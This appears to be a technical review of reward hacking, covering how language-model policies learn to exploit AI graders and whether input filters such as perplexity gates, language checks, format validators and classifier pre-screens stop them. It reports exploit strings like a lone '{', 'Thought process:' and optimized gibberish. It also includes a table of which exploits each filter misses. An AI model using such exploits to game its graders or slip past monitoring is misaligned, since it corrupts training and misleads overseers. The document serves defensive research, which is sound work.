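# Input filters in front of AI graders, and whether optimization finds ways around them

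## Graders, input filters and optimization

A grader is an automatic system that scores what a language model writes. Developers use graders to pick the best of several answers, to compare models and to train them, since people cannot read the hundreds of answers a training run produces at every step. Graders make mistakes, including crude ones, and sometimes score gibberish above a good answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that one published math grader accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems. An exploit is an output that gets a high score it does not deserve.

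Many exploits look nothing like an honest answer, so a developer might be able to catch them with an input filter, which checks an output before the grader scores it and can reject it, lower its reward or drop it. After the filter is installed, the same search or training run continues against the filtered grader. If another bad output passes the filter and still earns a high score, it is a surviving exploit, and the optimization can favor it just as it favored the old one.

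### Graders and reward hacking

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Annotators see two responses and pick the better one, and training adjusts the network until its numbers predict their choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that annotators prefer response i to response j at 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))), where r_i and r_j are the network's numbers for the two responses. A response that scores 2 points higher thus has an 88% chance of being chosen. This procedure does not determine what the network returns for text unlike anything the annotators compared.

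An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an answer or compare two. The prompt may contain a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted combination of these yes-or-no decisions.

A verifier decides whether an answer matches a reference. Some verifiers use rules. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes one that extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem, rewrites it and the reference in a common form, and compares the two with algebra software. When correct answers vary too much in form for a rule, developers use a language model to make the comparison. The graders that Lyu and colleagues studied are LLM judges used in this way.

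The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces each grader's errors to what the grader leaves out. A reward model reduces many human values to one number and ends up rewarding surface traits such as an authoritative tone. An LLM judge has the blind spots of its underlying model. A rule-based verifier checks the final answer but not the steps, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

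The policy is the model whose outputs the grader scores. The symbol r* denotes the quality developers want, and r̃ denotes the score the grader gives. A grader is misspecified if it ranks some outputs differently from r*. Every practical grader is misspecified, but this alone need not do much harm. Reward hacking, as Wang and colleagues define it, occurs when optimization shifts the policy toward outputs that raise r̃ while lowering r*. Each such output is an exploit, and reward hacking makes exploits common.

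### Three ways to optimize against a grader

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change, but the selected answers drift from its usual ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, puts this drift at log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 6 units for a thousand samples and only about 10 for sixty thousand, so the selected answers stay close to text that the policy already writes.

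Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to track reward hacking as it grew. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the labels instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimized against them. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, that score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n, peaking at d = α/(2β), and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the small reward model and how much data it was trained on.

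In direct search, a program changes a few tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a string, checks whether the objective improved, and repeats. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested filters against a well-known search of this type, which combines gradients with random trials. The search targeted a chat model's refusals, but the same method can be applied to a grader. It optimized a suffix of 20 tokens over 500 steps, with a budget of 513,000 model evaluations. Direct search can find strings that a policy would be very unlikely to write, and without further constraints they are usually gibberish.

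Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The algorithm that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 8 in the runs of Lyu and colleagues. The grader gives each output a reward R. The algorithm then computes the output's advantage,

A = (R − mean)/std,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. An update makes every token of an output with positive advantage more probable and every token of one with negative advantage less probable, within limits on how far one update can go. An older algorithm, PPO, needed a second large network to estimate what reward to expect; in GRPO the group mean does that work.

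An output therefore gains only by outscoring other answers to the same prompt. If the whole group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Magistral* describes discarding such groups. A rare reward also gives a larger advantage than a common one. With yes-or-no rewards and groups of eight, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted output as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts only one output, its advantage is 2.47, but if it accepts seven, each gets 0.35. An exploit is thus reinforced most strongly on problems that the policy cannot solve honestly, and in Lyu and colleagues' runs exploitation took hold only on hard problems.

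### Four filters

**Perplexity gates.** A language model assigns a probability to every next token given the tokens before it. Perplexity, in the definition of Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(x_i | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 16 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. A perplexity gate rejects text above some threshold, which is specific to the model, the tokenizer and the method of calculation. For example, Hugging Face measured the perplexity of a version of GPT-2 on the same test text as 19.44 when the model read separate chunks, and 16.44 when the chunks overlapped to give each token more context.

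Averaging over the whole answer hides short anomalies. In a 500-token answer, 490 ordinary tokens might have a negative log-probability of 2.5 each, and 10 strange ones might have 12 each (about six chances in a million). The ordinary text alone would have a perplexity of exp(2.5), or 12.2. The strange tokens raise the mean to 2.69 and the perplexity to 14.7, which no sensible threshold would catch. The windowed form of the gate computes perplexity over short stretches and flags the text if any stretch is too improbable. A ten-token window covering exactly the strange tokens has a perplexity of about 163,000, and one covering only half of them has a perplexity of about 1,400.

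The length of the window matters a lot. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) specifies a filter for LLM judges that computes perplexity with the smallest GPT-2. It flags text with a perplexity above 100, or below 5 to catch formulaic text. It also computes perplexity in 50-token windows and flags a text if the standard deviation across windows is above 20. A 50-token window containing the ten strange tokens above has a perplexity of only 81. Whether the standard deviation rule catches them depends on where they fall in the text.

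Honest text can be improbable too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as content with naturally high perplexity, and many graded answers consist of these. The paper also notes that a perplexity check may add almost no computation, because a model already computes token probabilities as it generates. During training, though, reinforcement makes an exploit more probable under the policy, so a filter that used the policy's own probabilities would become less likely to catch the exploit as it spread. A separate, fixed reference model avoids this but requires one more pass over the text.

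Developers use **language identification** to reject answers in the wrong language or in a mixture of languages. The usual tool is a classifier built with fastText, an open-source library. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) describes how the classifier computes its result. It breaks each word into character n-grams, which are short runs of neighboring letters, and adds up the learned vectors for those n-grams to get a vector for the word. If the word is frequent, the sum also includes a learned vector for the whole word. The classifier then averages the word vectors over the text, takes the dot product of that average with a learned vector for each language, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one.

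The calculation uses only letter sequences, so fluent English nonsense counts as English. Short texts also cause errors. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID, a fastText-style classifier that covers more than 2,000 languages, gave the correct language a mean probability of 0.98 on whole sentences but 0.31 on single words. It labeled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. A classifier that returns only the most likely language also cannot report that a sentence contains two.

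**Format validators** check a response's structure. *Magistral* describes a typical one, which requires a response to begin with an opening reasoning tag, contain exactly one pair of reasoning tags, and then give a mathematical answer inside a LaTeX box or a program inside a marked code block. If any condition fails, the reward is 0 and grading stops. If all hold, the response earns 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. A lone "{" would fail because it has neither tags nor a box, but it would pass if it were boxed after correctly tagged reasoning. Whether it earned the remaining 0.9 would then depend on the verifier.

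**Classifier pre-screens** use a second model, trained or prompted for the purpose, to estimate how suspect an output is. Maloyan and Namiot specify a small text classifier, RoBERTa, that they fine-tuned on 10,000 adversarial and benign prompts and that flags anything scoring above 0.8. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used two others in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. One is a probe, a small network that takes the policy's internal activations and returns a number between 0 and 1. The other is a large language model, prompted with a general description of reward hacking, that returns a score from 0 to 10. They set both thresholds to flag about 5% of honest validation outputs.

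### What happens to a flagged output

A system can give a flagged output zero reward, as *Magistral* describes for bad formatting. It can also subtract a penalty. *FEVO* (2025), on a language model for finance, reports a reward of −2.0 for a wrong format, in which case the answer isn't checked. A well-formatted response gets −1.5 for a wrong answer and 2.0 for a right one. A response that is not consistently in either Chinese or English loses another 0.5. Finally, a system can drop the output from training, which Wong and colleagues call screening.

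Under GRPO, these choices produce different advantages. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains two correct answers, five wrong answers with no exploit, and one exploit that the grader would accept. The table gives the advantages for each choice. The calculation uses the standard deviation from the formula of Lyu and colleagues and assumes that a dropped output leaves the group before the mean is taken.

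| Treatment of the exploit | Correct answers | Honest wrong answers | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, reward 1 | +1.21 | −0.72 | +1.21 |
| Flagged, reward 0 | +1.62 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Flagged, reward −1 | +1.37 | −0.20 | −1.76 |
| Flagged and dropped | +1.46 | −0.59 | no update |

A reward of zero treats the exploit like any other failure. If nothing in the group succeeds, all eight rewards are equal and the exploit has no effect on training. A reward of −1 would instead give the exploit an advantage of −2.47 and each honest failure +0.35, so the policy moves away from the flagged pattern even when it has no correct answer to move toward. Dropping the output neither rewards nor punishes the pattern. Penalties look better on this arithmetic, but they also push the policy to change whatever triggers the flag, and only training runs can show which effect is stronger.

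### Two error rates that share a name

A filter can flag an honest output, which is a false alarm, or let a bad one through, which is a miss. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. The false-alarm rate, the share of honest outputs that the filter flags, depends heavily on which honest outputs are counted. Jain and colleagues set their perplexity threshold at the highest value of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter flagged none of those prompts. Averaged over five models, the same rule flagged 6% of ordinary user instructions in its plain form and 9% in its windowed form, and it flagged as many as 16% with one of the models.

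When exploits are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is low. If one output in a thousand is an exploit, and a filter catches 90% of exploits with a 5% false-alarm rate, then among 100,000 outputs it flags 90 exploits and 4,995 honest answers. A larger share of the flags is correct once exploits become common, but the filter is meant to prevent them from becoming common.

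The grader's false-positive rate, by contrast, is the share of bad outputs of a given kind that the grader accepts, such as the 63% for "{". The two are easy to confuse because Lyu and colleagues use FPR for this rate, while Wong and colleagues use it for a filter's false alarms. A grader's false positive lets a bad output earn reward, while a filter's false alarm keeps a good output from earning it. An exploit survives only if the filter misses it and the grader accepts it.

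Neither rate reflects how often the policy writes the exploit. Lyu and colleagues multiply that frequency by the grader's false-positive rate and call the product exposure. If a policy produces "{" in 1% of the 256 answers it writes per training step, and the grader accepts 63% of those answers, the policy is rewarded for the exploit about 1.6 times per step.

### Kinds of evidence

An audit feeds chosen strings to a grader and counts how many it accepts. Lyu and colleagues audited seven LLM judges with 14 strings on 471 problems. Audits take little compute and measure the grader precisely, but they don't measure the policy. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their main training runs. The string with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only 6 of those runs, while the string with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12.

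A theoretical result applies to any optimizer, as long as its assumptions hold. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) assumed that the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. They proved that the attainable gain then grows roughly as √min{K, log M}, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Beyond some point, further optimization helps only with exponentially more data. They also tested the formula on real reward models, where it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Many theoretical results have not been tested this way, so their reliability depends on whether their assumptions are realistic.

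Fixed tests run a filter on exploits that someone found without the filter in place. They yield catch rates and false-alarm rates, but they make the filter look stronger than it is because none of those exploits were selected to pass it. In an adaptive test, the search for exploits takes the filter into account. Jain and colleagues, for instance, added a perplexity term to the objective of their string search. A successful search proves that exploits can get past the filter, but a failed one may reflect either a strong filter or a weak search with too small a budget. Jain and colleagues tie their own results to the optimizers available in 2023.

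Controlled training runs give the best evidence on cause and effect because they change one thing, such as the judge or the treatment of flagged outputs, and hold the rest constant. They require a measure of true quality that the policy never trains against, such as a hidden answer checker or, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the unanimous verdict of three stronger judges. The runs are also small. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and Wong and colleagues trained one with 4 billion, each for a few hundred steps. Exploits may also be rare unless researchers introduce them. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from Lyu and colleagues' original policy fell into any of the 14 exploit families, so they planted the exploit strings in an earlier stage of training.

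Case reports such as *Magistral* and *FEVO* describe the checks that developers used while trying to build a good model. The models and budgets are realistic, but the reports seldom include a matching run without the check. *Magistral* mentions that preliminary runs without a language constraint often mixed English, Chinese and Russian, which is useful to know but falls short of an experiment. If such a report doesn't mention surviving exploits, that is weak evidence that there were none, because the developers may not have looked for them.

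Deployed systems, such as programs that score student essays, also have users with their own reasons to adapt, along with many honest writers. They are therefore a good source of evidence on false alarms but a poor one on misses, because an essay that gets past both the filter and the grader is recorded as a good essay.

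## Exploits found in graders that have no filter

A developer choosing a filter needs to know which exploits it would have to stop. Several groups have attacked or audited graders without filters and found exploits ranging from two thousand tokens of gibberish to a single blank space.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They trained a policy with GRPO on 10,000 real user prompts, using the reward model's score as the only reward. A fixed substitution between the policy and the reward model turned the policy's tokens into different ones. The policy could start from its usual fluent writing, but the reward model received text with no linguistic meaning. The substitution came from a mismatch between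 two models' vocabularies in one setting and from a random shuffle of a single vocabulary in the other.

They then scored eight outputs for each of 100 new prompts and compared them with answers written by GPT-5.

| Text scored | Mean reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained gibberish, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% |
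| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained policy returned fragments of several languages mixed with repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule". This output scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. If the Bradley–Terry formula still held for such text, the mean gap of 26 points in the shuffled setting would imply that annotators prefer the gibberish by odds of more than 200 billion to one.

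Random tokens scored far below real answers, so this reward model does not reward text just for being strange. Shuffled outputs did even worse before any training, averaging −18.15, and about 1% of them beat GPT-5. The nonsense strings that get high scores from the reward model are rare, and optimization found them. An audit with random strings would have missed the flaw. A filter's catch rate on random strings also matters little here, because those strings score poorly anyway.

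The exploit also depended on length. Outputs from the first setting earned a mean reward above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens, but only about +7 when Zhang and colleagues cut them to 1,792. A slightly lower length limit would have removed this exploit, but training under that limit might well have produced another. The attack also worked on a second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, where outputs from the two settings averaged +16.86 and +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5 and −7.94 for random tokens.

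The study tested no filter. It also set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing held the policy close to its original behavior, and it used token substitution, which ordinary training runs don't. Without the substitution, a policy that starts with readable English would have to change a great deal to write such strings. The results show that high-scoring gibberish exists and that a search can find it from scores alone, but not how often normal training would produce it.

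### Near-empty answers

Optimization finds short, readable exploits much more easily. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across them when an ordinary training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging whether each response matched a reference answer. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens despite a small KL penalty. On 5,000 separate questions, the finished policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of its responses correct.

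They then tested a range of judges with ten such strings on five sets of problems. Four of the strings were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that might open a solution, including the word "Solution" in four languages. None of the strings contains an answer, so a judge is wrong whenever it accepts one.

| Judge | Mean acceptance | Highest acceptance | Where the highest occurred |
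|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, competition mathematics |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", grade-school arithmetic |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", grade-school arithmetic |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", mixed subjects |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", high-school mathematics |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, high-school mathematics |
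| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", competition mathematics |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", grade-school arithmetic |

The averages obscure large differences between question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as a correct answer on 57.7% of high-school mathematics problems but on none of the mixed-subject questions. A developer who had audited it only on the mixed-subject questions would have missed the problem.

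Larger judges were not safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted exploits least often, but it could barely grade. Among the usable sizes, the 7- and 14-billion models did best, and the 32- and 72-billion models accepted more exploits. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. Their evidence is that removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion model's mean acceptance from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, where judges often need to see the question, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help either, and raised the 7-billion model's acceptance on grade-school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%.

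Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, saw similar collapses with a newer judge, Qwen3-30B. They trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems in ten separate runs, five of which collapsed. Across these runs and ten more on grade-school arithmetic, 88% of the wrong outputs that the judge accepted were empty. A policy with 7 billion parameters still exploited the judge, but less.

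### Retraining the grader instead

A developer can also fix the grader itself instead of adding a filter. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it as an incorrect answer. They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting grader accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, and it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

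Most of that improvement seems to come from the ordinary examples. An earlier grader, fine-tuned from the same model on those 160,000 examples alone, accepted 1.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for the model before fine-tuning. Adding the truncated solutions mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that nobody in the original study trained a policy against the repaired grader. Li and colleagues did test that grader with new strings, at least one of which fooled it on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the problem set. They had found those strings by searching against other judges, so a search against the repaired grader might find strings that fool it more often.

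Recent judges resist the published strings. Lyu and colleagues audited two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted essentially nothing but "{". The other accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. But these strings were already public, and low acceptance of known strings is weak evidence that a judge will reject new ones. Li and colleagues found that the ten published strings together fooled Omni-Judge on less than 1% of problems in every set, while their own new strings fooled it on more than 96% in three of the four sets. The figure of less than 1% conflicts with the 14.3% mean in the table above, so acceptance evidently depends on the test setup as well as the judge.

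### Exploits in mathematical verifiers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based verifiers for mathematics almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones, such as 45° when the reference answer was π/4. They therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for one trained with rules alone.

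Next they fine-tuned the small model to verify answers. On a fixed set of difficult answers, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it was worse as a source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward it gave rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which graded samples of the same policy's outputs as an independent check, marked fewer and fewer of them correct. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long runs of random characters. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above rules alone. On a second mathematics dataset, the fine-tuned verifier clearly lowered the score, to 55.5 against 58.7 for rules. On a science dataset, the policy ended at 35.9, below the 36.4 it had scored before training.

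In one published example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier interpreted the brace as the set {0.3}, equated that set with its single element, and accepted the answer. In both this example and the published gibberish example, the exploit is in the field for the extracted answer, so a format check that tests only whether an answer can be extracted would have passed both.

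Huang and colleagues then tested 16 language-model verifiers on 471 problems with 13 categories of exploit. Besides symbols and gibberish, these include bare verdicts ("True"), repeated verdicts, verdicts wrapped in markup or spelled in look-alike letters, and claims of correctness in another language. Others assert that the answer is right, with an appeal to authority or an empty explanation, or are written to look like instructions or system messages to the grader. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted the empty explanations 77.9% of the time. Some verifiers even accepted random characters, which the Skywork reward model had scored very low. The off-the-shelf model from the training runs accepted them 20.8% of the time, so noise that fails against one grader can still work against another.

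The two audits got very different results for Qwen2.5-72B. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted single punctuation marks on more than 75% of high-school mathematics problems, while Huang and colleagues found that it accepted lone symbols 0.4% of the time. Differences in the prompts probably explain most of this gap. Huang and colleagues gave their off-the-shelf verifiers a prompt that omitted the question and told them to reject nonsense. Leaving out the question had also sharply reduced acceptance in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

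xVerify, a language model fine-tuned to return a verdict without writing out any reasoning, resisted the exploits well. Neither of its two versions accepted more than 1.1% of any category of exploit. In a training run with the larger version, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's through 550 steps. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing reasoning, since exploits can steer a verifier's reasoning toward the wrong verdict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general-purpose judges in the main audit by Zhao and colleagues also answered yes or no without reasoning, and many of them accepted a lone colon as a correct answer.

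This evidence relies heavily on one family of models. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed audits understate the problem, because a policy's outputs change during training and the audit strings do not. They note that nobody has measured this directly.

### Which filter could catch which exploit

The table at the end of this section is based on reasoning, not measurement. It assumes a perplexity gate loose enough to pass legitimate mathematics and code, a language filter that expects English, a format validator that requires tagged reasoning followed by a non-empty boxed answer, and a pre-screen prompted to flag responses that make no real attempt at the task. It covers exploits as the studies found them, before any policy has adapted to a filter.

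Gibberish seems easy to catch with perplexity and language checks, but the optimized strings repeat themselves, and a language model soon assigns high probability to a repeated fragment. The average perplexity over 2,048 tokens could therefore look normal, so a filter would do better to check the opening tokens separately.

"Thought process:" is ordinary English, so it passes both checks. An empty answer has no tokens, so its perplexity is undefined and the developer has to write a separate rule for it. Li and colleagues report that their strings had perplexities between 1 and 100 under the model that produced them, while strings from gradient-based attacks have perplexities in the millions. A threshold of 100, like the one Maloyan and Namiot specify, would pass nearly all of Li and colleagues' strings if the gate's own model gave similar values.

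Rules against suspicious content help with only some judges. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained special symbols, chat markers, verdict words or references to the answer. The share of problems on which at least one string fooled the judge then fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B. The word "Okay," submitted as the whole answer, fooled Qwen3-30B on 50% to 87% of problems.

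The remaining option is a format validator that checks for a missing answer. It can reject an opener because nothing follows it. If the answer must be a number or a formula, the validator can also parse the contents of the box and reject "{" or "True". But developers mostly use language-model graders for tasks where answers vary too much for such a rule.

*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for language-model agents, describes a training run in which the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code-like strings until the judge accepted them. Adding a general style check to the verifier stopped this. The paper doesn't report how often the check caught such messages or how often it flagged legitimate ones. If such a check is itself a language model, it may accept some of the same strings that fool the grader.

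| Exploit | Perplexity gate | Language identification | Format validator | Classifier pre-screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized gibberish | Likely, especially in windows | Likely, if it rejects uncertain labels | Yes, if no boxed answer | Likely |
| Random characters | Yes | Possibly, if it rejects uncertain labels | Only if unboxed, or if it parses the box | Likely |
| Empty answer or lone symbol | Unreliable, too few tokens | No, there are no letters to classify | Yes, unless the symbol is boxed and unparsed | Likely |
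| Fluent opener, such as "Thought process:" | No | No | Yes, no answer follows | Likely |
| Claim in English that the answer is correct | No | No | Only if unboxed, or if it parses the box | Likely |
| The same claim in another language | Unlikely | Likely, but short text causes errors | Only if unboxed, or if it parses the box | Likely |
| Instruction or fake system message to the grader | Unlikely | No | Only if unboxed, or if it parses the box | Possibly, but it may obey the instruction |
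| Code-like strings in a free-text field | Unlikely, honest code also scores high | Unreliable | No, any text is valid there | Likely |

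## What theory predicts when a filter is added

None of the four filters catches every kind of exploit, so some will usually survive. A simple mathematical model predicts what happens to them as training continues. F(y) is 1 if the output y passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't, and R(y) is the grader's score. Training maximizes the mean score, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy π0:

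E[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π0),

where the policy π can write only outputs with F(y) = 1, and E is the mean over those outputs. The smaller β is, the less it costs to move away from π0, so a small β means strong optimization pressure.

### The best policy under a filter

The policy that maximizes this objective is

π*(y) = π0(y) F(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put π* into the definition of the KL divergence. For any policy π that writes only accepted outputs,

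KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π0) − E[R(y)]/β + log Z.

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

E[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π0) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest at π = π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof without a filter, and adding a filter only shrinks the set of allowed outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with π0 as the prior and the reward as evidence. In this interpretation, a hard filter is evidence that completely rules out some outputs.

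The filter has no effect on the odds between two outputs that both pass. As *GARDO* (2025) points out for the unfiltered case, those odds are

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π0(y₁)/π0(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β),

and F does not appear. A hard filter deletes the rejected outputs and scales up everything else by the same factor, so surviving exploits gain share along with honest answers. Honest answers that the filter always rejects disappear too. If a perplexity gate rejects dense but correct code, the best policy under that gate never writes such code.

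Giving flagged outputs a reward of zero has nearly the same effect as deleting them, as long as honest answers score well above zero. But reward models can give honest answers negative scores, and a flagged output would then get a higher reward than an honest one.

### A worked example

Suppose the starting policy writes honest answers with probability about 0.999, fluent exploits with probability 0.001 and gibberish exploits with probability 0.000001. The grader gives them rewards of 1, 6 and 16, respectively. At β = 1, the weights are 0.999 × e¹ = 2.72 for honest answers, 0.001 × e⁶ = 0.40 for fluent exploits and 0.000001 × e¹⁶ = 8.89 for gibberish. Dividing each weight by the total gives its share.

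| β | Filter | Honest answers | Fluent exploits | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 98.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | Blocks all gibberish | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 1 | None | 23% | 3% | 74% |
| 1 | Blocks all gibberish | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.5 | None | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | Blocks all gibberish | 4% | 96% | 0% |

At β = 2 the filter has little effect. At β = 1 the policy writes mostly gibberish without the filter and mostly honest answers with it. At β = 0.5 the filter still blocks all the gibberish, but fluent exploits outnumber honest answers. Without the filter, gibberish overtakes honest answers once β falls below about 1.09. Fluent exploits overtake them below about 0.72 when the filter is present. The filter matters most when β is between these two thresholds.

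*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar model with one class of bad outputs. If these have a total starting probability of ε and the grader scores them γ points above good outputs, they make up most of the outputs once 1/β exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ. The grader can look accurate until then. In this model, a bad output is truly worth one point less than a good one, so the grader's mean squared error on ordinary samples is ε(1 + γ)², which is only 0.036 with the numbers for the fluent exploits.

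The paper also proves that labeling samples from the starting policy is an inefficient way to find such errors, because those samples rarely include the bad outputs. It proposes labeling outputs from a policy already optimized against the grader, with extra weight on improbable ones. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the grader with these labels reduced reward hacking, while labels on ordinary samples left it in place. Ordinary samples are probably also a poor guide for designing a filter, since they contain few of the exploits it will have to stop.

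### How much a better filter helps

A real filter catches only some of the outputs in a class. According to *Odds Law* (2026), passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the share of correct answers the check accepts, divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. A filter that passes 95% of honest answers and 1% of fluent exploits multiplies those odds by 95.

That factor stays the same however hard the policy optimizes, but the rewards in the example shift the odds toward fluent exploits by a factor of exp(5/β), which is 148 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.5 and 485 million at β = 0.25. Adding the 95-fold filter lowers the takeover point from β = 0.72 to β = 0.44. Better filters help, but with steeply diminishing returns, because each further tenfold cut in surviving exploits raises the tolerable pressure, 1/β, by the same 0.46.

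This calculation assumes that the filter always misses the same 1% of exploits. If it instead missed each exploit at random 1% of the time and flagged outputs earned zero, a fluent exploit would earn 0.06 on average and would never be worth writing. Fixed classifiers make repeatable errors, which may partly explain why Wong and colleagues found that realistic monitors did worse than idealized ones of similar accuracy.

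### A perplexity gate and a KL penalty

A perplexity gate and a KL penalty both discourage text to which a language model assigns low probability. Using both is not redundant, because the gate limits each output, while the penalty applies to an average over the whole policy.

The surprisal of an output y is −log π0(y). If the gate uses π0 as its reference model, it accepts an output whose surprisal per token is below a threshold. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity that the KL divergence equals the policy's mean surprisal minus its entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are.

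KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even if a policy occasionally produces extreme outputs. In the worked example, a policy that writes gibberish 1% of the time and is otherwise honest has a KL divergence of only 0.08, and the gibberish raises its mean reward by 0.15. At β = 1, that gain exceeds the KL penalty. A gate that catches gibberish would block every instance.

The penalty, on the other hand, rises with repetition, which the gate does not measure. Take an ordinary 500-token answer with a perplexity of 12.2 and a surprisal of about 1,250. A policy that always wrote this answer would have zero entropy and a KL divergence of about 1,250, yet every copy would pass the gate. The starting policy also writes text with high surprisal, but its entropy equals its average surprisal, so its KL divergence is zero.

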